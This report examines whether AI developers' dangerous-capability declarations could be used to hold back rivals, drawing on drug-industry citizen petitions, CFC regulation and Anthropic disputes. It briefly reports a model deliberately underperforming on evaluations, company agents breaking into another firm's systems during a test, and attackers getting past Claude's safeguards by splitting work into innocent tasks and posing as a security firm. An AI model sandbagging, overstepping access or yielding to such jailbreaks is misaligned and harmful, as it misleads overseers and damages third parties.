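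Gradual progress also gives a developer some choice over when to declare a dangerous capability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it rated the agent High in biology even though the agent was only slightly more capable than earlier models, which were "already on the cusp". OpenAI reasoned that small increases add up, so it had to draw the line somewhere. That reasoning is sensible, but it could also have supported a declaration one release earlier or later. In the previous section's example, a freeze did not benefit the leader if it began after the rival had caught up, so moving the declaration by a few months could determine whether it benefits the leader.

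### Precaution and proof

The standard of proof allows the most discretion. OpenAI has made some declarations because it had found the capability, and others because it could not rule the capability out.

| Date | Model and level | OpenAI's claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | No definitive evidence; rated High as a precaution | Small gains over models already near the threshold |
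| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out | Passes on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Meets the threshold | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |

In the February case, OpenAI described good results on its three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which didn't settle the rating, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Irregular's results could have supported the opposite decision. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86%, 72% and 53% of the time in Irregular's three categories of hacking challenge. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High in cybersecurity, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular ran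 it with different software.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company ran the tests in the few days before the first Astra announcement and reached its conclusion the night before.

The September finding was more specific. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In another test it found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Outsiders could in principle check whether such flaws exist, but whether these results amount to "many" critical systems is still a matter of judgement.

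A company's claim that it cannot rule out a capability is much harder to disprove. Suppose a developer concludes that a model has an ability only when it is at least 90% sure, and rules the ability out only when it thinks the chance is below 5%. If it estimates after testing that the chance is at least 5% but below 90%, it can truthfully say both that it has no definitive evidence of the ability and that it cannot rule the ability out.

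A critic could disprove the second statement only with evidence that the chance was below 5%. A poor test score might not be enough, because OpenAI's framework treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Over-reporting is therefore hard to prove under such a rule. A dishonest company would claim a doubt it did not have, and probably only its internal records could expose that.

A precaution can also turn into a finding as people repeat it. OpenAI was careful in its documents about GPT-5.3-Codex, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". This may have been just shorthand. But if a trigger depended on public statements, it would matter which version counted.

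### The case for acting under uncertainty

The precautionary standard is easy to defend when the possible harm is very large. Under simple assumptions, a precaution that would prevent the harm entirely is worth taking if the probability that the model has the ability is greater than

cost of the precaution ÷ expected harm if the model has the ability and nobody acts

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability, released without protection, would have a 1% chance of causing $200bn in damage, which is an expected harm of $2bn. Safeguards costing $100m are then worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%. A freeze costing developers and their customers $1.5bn would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 75%.

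These figures are invented, and a larger estimate of the harm would justify the freeze at a lower probability. But evidence that is strong enough for one company to add safeguards can easily be too weak to justify stopping an industry. OpenAI's precautionary declarations were a case of one company adding safeguards, since they led to restrictions on its own models.

This approach has defenders both inside and outside OpenAI. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, held up the ChatGPT agent decision as a model for other developers. Fortune (2025) quotes someone at OpenAI who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. Anthropic had done much the same two months before OpenAI, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, without having determined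 whether the model required them. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

The biology declarations concerned whether a model could help a novice create a biological threat. A trial that ran from June to August 2025 gives some idea of how much models of that time helped with the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. At random, 77 were assigned to a group that could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers running. Participants had to choose their own materials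 and received training only in safety and the use of AI models.

The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI did not appear to help.

But only nine people finished, so the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. By the usual statistical rules, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

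Other results tended to favor the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

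This is some evidence that test scores had risen faster than practical usefulness. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. OpenAI's expert testers had similarly warned in 2025 that ChatGPT agent's errors could set back even people with some experience by months, and they expected it to be most helpful to graduate students with laboratory experience.

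The trial does not show that OpenAI's declaration was false. OpenAI made it on 17 July 2025, while the trial was still running, and claimed only that it lacked definitive evidence either way. The results are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. OpenAI's threshold also covers "novices" with a basic technical background in the subject, while about half the participants came from outside biology. The trial also did not test what an experienced biologist, a team or someone with more than eight weeks could do, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

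### What holds a developer back

A company's own staff may expose an overstated finding. Under OpenAI's framework, employees can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. This safeguard works best against false figures, because an engineer who knows that a figure is wrong has something definite to report, while one who merely thinks leadership was too cautious does not.

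Outsiders can also test a model once they have access to it, as METR did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer exaggerated an ordinary model's capabilities, outsiders might discover this within days of its release. But developers tend to give fewer people full access to models that seem more dangerous. OpenAI initially offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. That is a reasonable precaution against criminals, but it left few outsiders able to check OpenAI's assessment.

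Overstating a dangerous capability would most immediately hold back the developer's own model. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. The rating was only one reason for this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, during a test.

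OpenAI did lose time, but fairly little. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. A developer that already has most of its safeguards in place may therefore lose only a few weeks by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, and it might accept that delay if the declaration held back its rivals for longer.

### Pushing scores up and down

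Making a model look weak is generally easier than making it look strong. A tester can use a plain harness, allow one attempt instead of 16, leave the safeguards on or spend little time on prompts. None of this requires lying, and it can happen by accident. OpenAI says its models scored surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, and on at least one earlier public test, because the harness discarded their reasoning. A model may also lower its own score. Apollo Research, another outside testing group, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry.

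Raising a score is harder, because better prompts and tools can only bring out abilities that the model has. A higher score obtained this way is more accurate, so reporting it is not overstatement. To overstate a capability, a developer would have to give hints, choose easy tasks, count cheating as success or let the model find the answers online. These methods leave traces in the test records, but they can raise a score enough to matter. OpenAI once reported that its o3 model scored 43% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, just above the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs. The score fell below that median after OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers.

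A developer that wanted to hide an ability would therefore do so mainly through the way it ran its tests, but it could exaggerate one with less risk by leaving the scores alone and saying that it could not rule out the danger.

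## Have firms in other industries used safety findings to shut out rivals?

Regulators and courts have examined several such accusations, most of them about medicines. A drug company usually knows years ahead when competitors may start selling copies of its product, and a warning that the product is dangerous can delay the copies or keep them off the market. Some of these warnings had little evidence behind them. The regulator accepted at least one, although the company stood to gain a great deal from it.

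US drug law contains something close to a trigger for blocking rival products. A company that wants to sell a generic, a cheaper copy of an existing medicine, can rely on the original's approval instead of repeating its clinical trials if it shows that the copy is equivalent. But if the maker has stopped selling the original, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must determine why before it approves a copy. If the FDA concludes that the reason was safety or effectiveness, it will approve no more copies and can withdraw the approval of existing ones.

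A company can therefore profit by moving its customers to a new, patented version of a drug and then persuading the FDA that the old version was unsafe. Companies usually do this by filing a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone may submit. The drug company loses much less from the restriction than a leading AI developer would lose from a freeze, because the drug company has already replaced the restricted product.

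### Suboxone

Suboxone is a treatment for opioid addiction. Reckitt Benckiser's American drug subsidiary, later renamed Indivior, began selling it in 2002 as a tablet that dissolves under the tongue. Annual sales had passed $700m by 2009, when the tablets lost their legal protection from generics, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. In 2010 Reckitt launched a film with the same active ingredients and wrapped each dose in its own foil pouch. Pharmacists could not substitute a generic tablet for the film, so Reckitt was less likely to lose patients who switched to it.

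In September 2012 Reckitt announced that it would stop selling Suboxone tablets because young children were swallowing them by accident. It asked the FDA to refuse any similar addiction drug that lacked single-dose, child-resistant packaging and an extra education programme, and not to approve generic Suboxone until the agency had decided whether the tablets were being discontinued for safety reasons. In the study Reckitt relied on, the rate of accidental exposure among children under six was 7.8 times as high for the tablets as for the film.

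| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Suboxone tablets lose their protection from generics |
| June 2010 | First report of a child's death |
| September 2010 | Reckitt launches the film |
| August 2012 | Reckitt tells the FDA that its safety programme is in place and that it proposes no changes |
| 18 September 2012 | Reckitt tells the FDA that it will stop selling the tablets |
| 25 September 2012 | Reckitt files its petition |
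| 22 February 2013 | The FDA refuses the petition and approves two generics |
| March 2013 | Reckitt stops selling the tablets, and the generics go on sale |

The danger to children was real, and the FDA had already required stronger warnings about it. FDA data suggested that accidental exposures had peaked around 2010, but the agency found no evidence that the film's packaging had caused the decline. It told Reckitt that the study had not evaluated packaging or education, in a reply included as an exhibit in the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order Enforcing Civil Investigative* (2014). The new warnings, or better knowledge among doctors, could equally have explained the decline.

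FDA staff also read 187 case reports. Of the 131 that gave the amount swallowed, 112 involved no more than one tablet or film. Single-dose packaging limits how much a child can take after opening a package, so it would have made little difference to the dose in those cases. The FDA thought such packaging might still deter some children and referred the question to the agency responsible for packaging standards.

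In its reply, the FDA also criticised Reckitt's conduct. The company had kept selling tablets in bottles for more than two years after the first reported death, and the FDA wrote that the timing of Reckitt's announcement "cannot be ignored". According to a footnote, Reckitt had learned the generics' likely release dates from talks with their makers about a joint safety programme. AI developers that share safety information through an industry body or a common auditor could learn one another's release dates in the same way.

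In June 2013 the FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) formally confirmed that Reckitt had not withdrawn the tablets for safety reasons. Generics were on sale by then, but the FTC alleges that when they arrived, doctors were already writing 85% of Suboxone prescriptions for the film, partly because the company had raised the price of the tablets and promoted a "safety story" that no data supported. The generic makers lost those sales, and patients and public insurance programmes paid more.

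The FDA referred the matter to the FTC, whose investigation was slow. Reckitt claimed legal privilege over about 37,000 documents and handed over some 13,000 of them after the FTC objected. In 2014 the FTC went to court to get more of the documents. The parent company settled in July 2019, more than six years after the FDA's refusal, for about $1.4bn. The Justice Department said this sum consisted of $647m in forfeited proceeds, $700m to settle civil claims and $50m for the FTC, and that the settlement also covered allegations about how the company had marketed the drug to doctors. CNN (2019) reported that Reckitt denied all the allegations and said it had acted lawfully at all times.

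Indivior, by then a separate company, settled in 2020. One of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to a felony, though the plea did not concern the petition. The Justice Department's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty to Felony Charge* reports that the subsidiary admitted sending false data to the Massachusetts Medicaid programme in October 2012 to show that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children. Two months later the programme announced that it would pay for the film for patients with children under six, according to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Indivior’s Chief Executive Officer Pleads Guilty*. The FTC collected a further $10m to settle its claim that the company had filed a meritless petition to gain time. None of these settlements established in court that the petition was dishonest.

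An AI developer would be in a similar position if it finished building its own safeguards and then, shortly before a rival's launch, reported that models without such safeguards were too dangerous to release. Like Reckitt, it could point to a real hazard and to a product that avoided it. A regulator would have to determine whether the safeguards actually reduced the hazard, the question on which Reckitt's petition failed. It would also have to do so quickly, because a penalty six years later would come long after the developer's lead had ended.

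### Opana ER

Endo Pharmaceuticals made a bolder request in August 2012. Its painkiller Opana ER releases an opioid slowly, and people were crushing the tablets to get the whole dose at once. Endo replaced them that year with a version that was harder to crush. According to the FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), the company asked the agency to find that Endo had discontinued the original for safety reasons, to refuse pending applications for generics, and to withdraw approvals that other companies already held.

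Endo cited company data in which the new version's abuse rate was 79% lower than that of generics without the crush-resistant design. GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics* reports that Opana ER had sales of $384m in 2011, and that Endo estimated a refusal could cost it up to $120m in 2013.

The FDA denied Endo's petition on 10 May 2013. It accepted that the new tablets were harder to crush, but found that people could still defeat the slow-release design by cutting, grinding or chewing them, and could still prepare them for snorting with ordinary tools. *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons* (Karst, 2013) quotes the FDA as adding that some data suggested the new version was easier to prepare for injection than the old one. Endo's figures on abuse came from early and inconclusive studies. *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban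 Generic Painkiller* (Gaffney, 2013) lists the FDA's other criticisms, including small samples, confusion about which drug people had taken, and a baseline that may have been artificially high.

Endo said it was "extremely disappointed" and that the decision would increase drug abuse. It had support from people with no obvious stake in its profits. Harold Rogers, whose home state of Kentucky had suffered badly from painkiller abuse, chaired the House committee that approves the FDA's budget. He told the agency that he was disappointed too, and said Congress was prepared to act if the FDA did not. In Yandle's terms, Rogers was a Baptist who wanted the same restriction as Endo, the bootlegger.

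The reformulated product itself proved dangerous. In March 2017 an advisory committee voted 18 to 8 that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks, according to the FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*. In June the FDA asked Endo to remove it from the market, and in July Endo announced that it would. The FDA's main concern was that people who abused the drug had switched from snorting to injecting it, and investigators had linked those injections to an HIV outbreak in Indiana.

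Endo may have been sincere in 2012, since a company can overrate its own product without lying. Its tablets did well in a narrow test of resistance to crushing, and Endo claimed from this that they were safer when people were determined to abuse them. An AI developer could similarly show that its safeguards stop the attacks in its own test set, then ask for a rule that excludes models without those safeguards. If the regulator agreed too readily, the rule might protect the developer from competition while users found other ways around the safeguards.

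### OxyContin

Less than a month before it refused Endo's petition, the FDA had accepted much the same argument from Purdue Pharma about OxyContin. Purdue had stopped shipping the original tablets in August 2010, after it introduced a version that resisted crushing and turned into a thick gel in water. According to the FDA, Purdue later asked the agency to withdraw approval of the original tablets and waived its right to a hearing. If the FDA agreed that the original tablets were unsafe, no generic maker could copy them.

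On 16 April 2013, the day a key patent was due to expire (Karst 2013, *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*), the FDA decided to accept no generics based on the original OxyContin. Its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013) concludes that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The decision hurt companies that had hoped to sell those generics and patients who would have paid less for them.

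The FDA had better evidence here than for Opana ER. Laboratory tests showed that the new tablets resisted a range of tools and solvents. In a clinical study, experienced recreational users liked snorting the crushed new tablets less than the crushed old ones. The FDA expected the changes to make injection difficult and to reduce snorting. Studies of actual use provided weaker evidence, and the FDA wrote that they "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in abuse by these routes.

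The FDA acted without waiting for proof, which it could justify because patients in pain got the same benefit from the drug's new version as from the old. A freeze on AI development would be harder to justify on evidence of similar strength, because it would deprive people of models that had no equivalent.

Regulators had reason to distrust Purdue, because in 2007 an affiliate had pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's potential for addiction and abuse. The FDA nevertheless accepted Purdue's claim about the new tablets after testing it against data from several kinds of study. Dismissing the claim because of Purdue's record or the convenient timing would have meant ignoring evidence about a real hazard.

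It is less clear whether the change helped the public. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimates that many users switched to heroin, and that the additional heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the deaths the new tablets prevented. The estimate is for the new tablets, not the exclusion of generics, but generics of the old type would have been another source of supply. A finding about one product can be correct even if restricting that product mostly sends people to a substitute. Under a freeze on AI developers, the substitute might be a foreign or openly released model.

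Gaffney mentions that the outcomes may also have differed because Endo already faced generic competition. Granting its petition would have meant removing several products from the market, whereas Purdue's patent had kept generics out until the day of the decision. The FDA did not give this as a reason. If it did matter, it would fit Salop and colleagues' prediction that a firm can more easily obstruct a competitor that has not yet entered the market.

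### Avastin and Lucentis

In Italy, competition authorities accused two companies of exaggerating the danger of Avastin, a cheap treatment, to protect Lucentis, an expensive one. Genentech, an American company owned by Roche, developed both drugs. Regulators had approved Avastin for cancer and Lucentis for a common cause of blindness in older people. Eye doctors found that small doses of Avastin seemed to work as well as Lucentis, and used it in eyes without formal approval. An injection of Lucentis cost about €900 in Italy, while one of Avastin cost at most about €80.

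Roche sold Avastin, and Novartis sold Lucentis outside the United States. But Roche had a reason to prefer Lucentis, because Novartis paid it royalties on each sale. Roche asked the European Medicines Agency to add warnings about use in the eye to Avastin's official product information, and sought approval to send doctors a formal warning. In 2012 the Italian medicines agency stopped paying for Avastin as an eye treatment, but it reversed that decision two years later.

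In 2014 the Italian Competition Authority fined Roche and Novartis a total of just over €180m. It found that they had agreed to exaggerate the differences between the drugs by spreading alarm about Avastin, and estimated that this had cost the health service €45m in 2012 alone. The companies denied any agreement. They said that they had raised genuine concerns about a drug not approved for use in the eye, and that Roche had a legal duty to report side effects.

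Both sides had evidence they could cite. In a large American trial published in 2011, the two drugs preserved sight about equally well, but 24.1% of patients on Avastin had a serious medical problem within a year, compared with 19.0% on Lucentis. Many of those problems had no known connection with the drug. A 2014 Cochrane review pooled nine trials with 3,665 patients and found no clear difference between the drugs in deaths or serious side effects.

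When the companies appealed, an Italian court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. In January 2018 the Court ruled that an agreement between competitors restricts competition by its very purpose if it aims to reduce competition between two drugs by spreading misleading information about the side effects of one of them when the science is uncertain. The Court noted that only Roche, which held Avastin's approval, had a duty to report the drug's side effects, so if Novartis helped decide what to report, that suggested an aim other than safety. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines in 2019.

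Of these cases, the Roche and Novartis case most resembles a developer's claim that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The companies could cite a real trial and a real gap in knowledge. The authority won by showing how they had coordinated, without having to prove that Avastin was safe. An AI developer that exaggerated a doubt on its own would leave no evidence of coordination for investigators to find.

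### DuPont and the end of CFCs

CFCs were gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. DuPont was the world's largest producer in 1974, when two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The company disputed the evidence for years and promised to stop production if the science showed serious harm. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit, and the following year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production.

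On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March, a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs and began pressing other producers to do the same.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont had commercial reasons for changing its position. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. A ban would create a market for substitutes that cost more and were harder to make, and DuPont's research budget gave it a good chance of leading that market. Smaller producers had less money to develop substitutes, and buyers would have to pay more.

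A less calculating explanation fits the sequence of events at least as well. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when it thought regulation unlikely, and it opposed stricter controls for most of the following years. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, is sceptical of the popular story that the company backed controls because it already had substitutes. DuPont faced the prospect of lawsuits, public anger and separate American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. Once a limit was likely, it had reason to prefer one that covered everyone.

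Whatever DuPont's motives were, government and university scientists had established the hazard independently, mostly against the company's resistance, and later measurements confirmed it. That is the largest difference from an AI threshold report, for which the developer may be the only party with full access to the model. The limit on production did resemble a freeze in one respect, because it made the remaining CFCs scarce and valuable to the companies allowed to make them. Congress taxed the chemicals starting in 1990, partly to recover that windfall.

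### Asthma inhalers

The same treaty later raised the price of a common medicine. Asthma inhalers used CFCs as a propellant, and governments had exempted them from the phase-out while manufacturers developed alternatives. Several companies produced and patented inhalers that used a different propellant. The drug inside, albuterol, was available as a cheap generic, but the patents on the new devices kept generic makers out.

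Groups representing patients and doctors petitioned the FDA in 2003 to end the exemption for albuterol, and a consortium of inhaler manufacturers also lobbied for the change. They argued that safe alternatives existed and that the United States should meet its treaty commitments. Inhalers released a small amount of CFCs compared with earlier uses, so ending the exemption did little for the ozone layer by itself. The FDA decided in 2005 that the new inhalers were adequate replacements and banned the sale of the old ones after 2008.

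Jena and colleagues (2015) measured the effect on people with private insurance. Their average out-of-pocket cost for an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, and was still $21.00 in 2010. Use of the inhalers fell slightly. The study did not cover uninsured patients, who had to pay the full price.

The manufacturers gained because they owned the approved way of complying, so nobody had to exaggerate anything. In AI, a safeguard duty could have a similar effect if the law required a protection that one developer had patented or that only the largest companies could build, even if the report that led to the duty was entirely accurate.

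### How common are weak claims and uneven rules?

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied*, studied every petition to the FDA from 2011 to 2015 covered by a special law on requests to delay generic drugs. Brand-name companies filed 92% of the petitions, and the FDA denied 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of a patent or other protection expiring, and the FDA denied 98% of that group.

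These figures suggest that companies often used petitions to delay generics, but a denial does not prove dishonesty. A company may ask for more than it expects to get, and the FDA may refuse a request while taking the underlying concern seriously, as it did with Suboxone's packaging. Late filing can also be innocent, since a company has little reason to worry about a generic's safety until someone is about to sell one. But late filing combined with an almost total failure rate is harder to explain innocently.

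In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) studied a much larger set of rules: American workplace-safety and environmental rules and their effects on wages and profits across manufacturing. They considered differences in the cost of compliance and whether inspectors enforced rules more strictly against some firms than others. They estimated that large, unionised firms in the older industrial states gained at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. For some of the large firms, this gain exceeded the cost of compliance.

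The study covers ordinary rules that did not arise from reports of a sudden danger, and it measures who gained from them, not why legislators passed them. It still suggests that a regulator considering a restriction on AI developers should examine both whether the report is true and who would bear the burden.

### The cases nobody sees

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often firms misuse safety findings. Suppose 100 companies each report a danger to a regulator, whose response could also restrict their rivals, and 80 of the reports are honest. The regulator rejects 10 honest reports and 15 dishonest ones. Investigators look into these 25 and find incriminating documents at 10 of the dishonest companies. A historian who studied the resulting scandals would find that every company involved was guilty, although 80 of the original 100 were honest, and would miss the other 10 dishonest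 companies.

The record can therefore be biased in either direction. It contains too few honest reports, because a sound warning that leads to a sensible rule rarely attracts a lawsuit. It may also omit the most successful manipulation, because a company that fools the regulator completely can look like a responsible one.

Counting all petitions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The petitions about OxyContin came from parties who wanted to know whether Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons other than safety, so a count of successful petitions by brand-name companies would leave out Purdue's victory. Suspicious timing is also unusually easy to spot in drug cases, because patents have published expiry dates. An AI developer may have only rumours about when a rival will release its next model, so the developer's report could be strategic without any clear pattern in the dates.

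### What Congress did about delaying petitions

Congress tried to deal with the problem in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the main federal drug law. The section bars the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the agency decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must also answer the petition within 150 days, down from 180 before 2012. Some petitions about discontinued drugs, including Endo's, have a separate deadline of 270 days.

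The person who files a petition must certify that it includes the unfavourable information known to the petitioner, state roughly when the petitioner first learned of the facts, and disclose who is paying for the petition. These requirements address concealment and delay. If Reckitt's certificate had given a date in 2010, the FDA could have asked why the company waited until September 2012. A comment on somebody else's petition needs a similar statement. The FDA could not accept further comments that Reckitt sent in support of its own petition because they lacked one.

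The FDA may also deny a petition without a full review if the petitioner's primary purpose was to delay a generic and the petition does not "on its face raise valid scientific or regulatory issues". Generic makers asked the FDA to use this power against Reckitt, and it declined even though it found the company's timing suspicious. The second condition is probably why the power has been of so little use. A petition about children swallowing opioids raises a valid issue on its face, however weak its proposed remedy. In 2019 the FDA issued guidance on how it would recognise a petition filed for delay, with timing among the factors, and said it intended to refer such cases to the FTC.

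The deadlines appear to have worked better. The FDA answered Reckitt's petition after 150 days and Endo's after 270, in each case on the last day allowed. It has told Congress that petitions have delayed very few approvals since the law changed. That is an improvement on the old system, in which a petition could remain open indefinitely.

But the law did not stop companies from filing weak petitions. An earlier study by Carrier and Wander found that the FDA had denied 81% of brand-name companies' petitions against generics between 2001 and 2010. The 92% in the later study suggests that the petitions did not improve, although the two studies covered somewhat different sets. Whether petitions still cause delay is also not fully clear from the FDA's figures. The FDA approved two Suboxone generics on the day it refused Reckitt's petition. The generics may have become ready just then, or officials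 may have waited until they had answered the safety objection.

Companies also still have a large incentive to try. At its 2009 rate of sales, Suboxone brought in about $290m every 150 days. Even if the company had expected to lose only half of those sales to generics, a petition with a 5% chance of delaying generics by 150 days would still have protected about $7m of sales on average, probably far more than it cost to write.

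## Have AI developers used reports of danger against their rivals?

Critics have accused AI developers, and Anthropic more than any other, of using real hazards to hold back competitors, as the FTC accused Reckitt of doing. The public evidence is mostly statements, outside tests and dates, and doesn't include internal documents like those investigators obtained from Reckitt. To judge each episode, it helps to ask whether anyone independent confirmed the danger, whether a restriction on any rival followed, whether the developer that reported the danger gained or lost by doing so, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

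### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies steering regulation to serve themselves. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks also mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had been warning that developers do not fully understand the systems they are building.

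Sacks complained that Anthropic exaggerated the risks of AI to get headlines, and that it had an agenda in doing so, but he did not claim that it had invented the risks. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring collection of his remarks on a partisan site, quotes him from May 2025 calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about".

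The law in dispute was California's SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, while OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but that Congress was slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with lower revenue, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He also said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

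SB 53 would be a poor way to restrict startups, since its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. It may have given Anthropic a slight advantage, because the company's safety policy had been public since 2023 and it had less to change than a developer without one. Amodei's point about customers is only a partial answer, because Anthropic profits from startups that build products on Claude but has no such reason to protect startups that train competing models.

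A law that applied from 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and had no revenue exemption could cover developers much smaller than Anthropic. Sacks's charge would be stronger against a company that lobbied for such a law.

The October dispute involved no threshold report and no specific finding for outsiders to check, and no rival had to stop work because of it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but Sacks offered no direct evidence of the motive he alleged either.

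### The espionage report

A month later Anthropic did report a specific danger, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was helping a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

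Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote in a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He believed they wanted open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to be "regulated out of existence".

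Under LeCun's theory, regulation prompted by the attack could benefit Anthropic even though the attackers had used its own closed model. Anthropic could watch its users and ban the attackers' accounts, which the developer of a downloadable model cannot do. If Congress made every developer monitor its users for hacking, Anthropic could comply at little cost, while open-source developers might have to give up. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had money at stake because it was a leading publisher of open models at the time. Anthropic's announcement called for better detection and stronger safety controls across the industry but did not propose a law.

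Outside experts questioned the finding's importance more than its accuracy. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why attackers could get a model to do what they wanted 90% of the time when legitimate users could not. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers were not inventing anything new. They had relied on widely available tools that defenders already knew how to detect. Other critics complained that Anthropic had given no technical evidence for blaming the Chinese state. IBTimes UK reports that the company stood by its account and said it had not yet published all its evidence.

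Anthropic made one error that exaggerated the attack. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. But it also volunteered that Claude had invented some passwords and presented public information as secret, which made the attack less impressive. A company determined to frighten legislators would probably have left that out.

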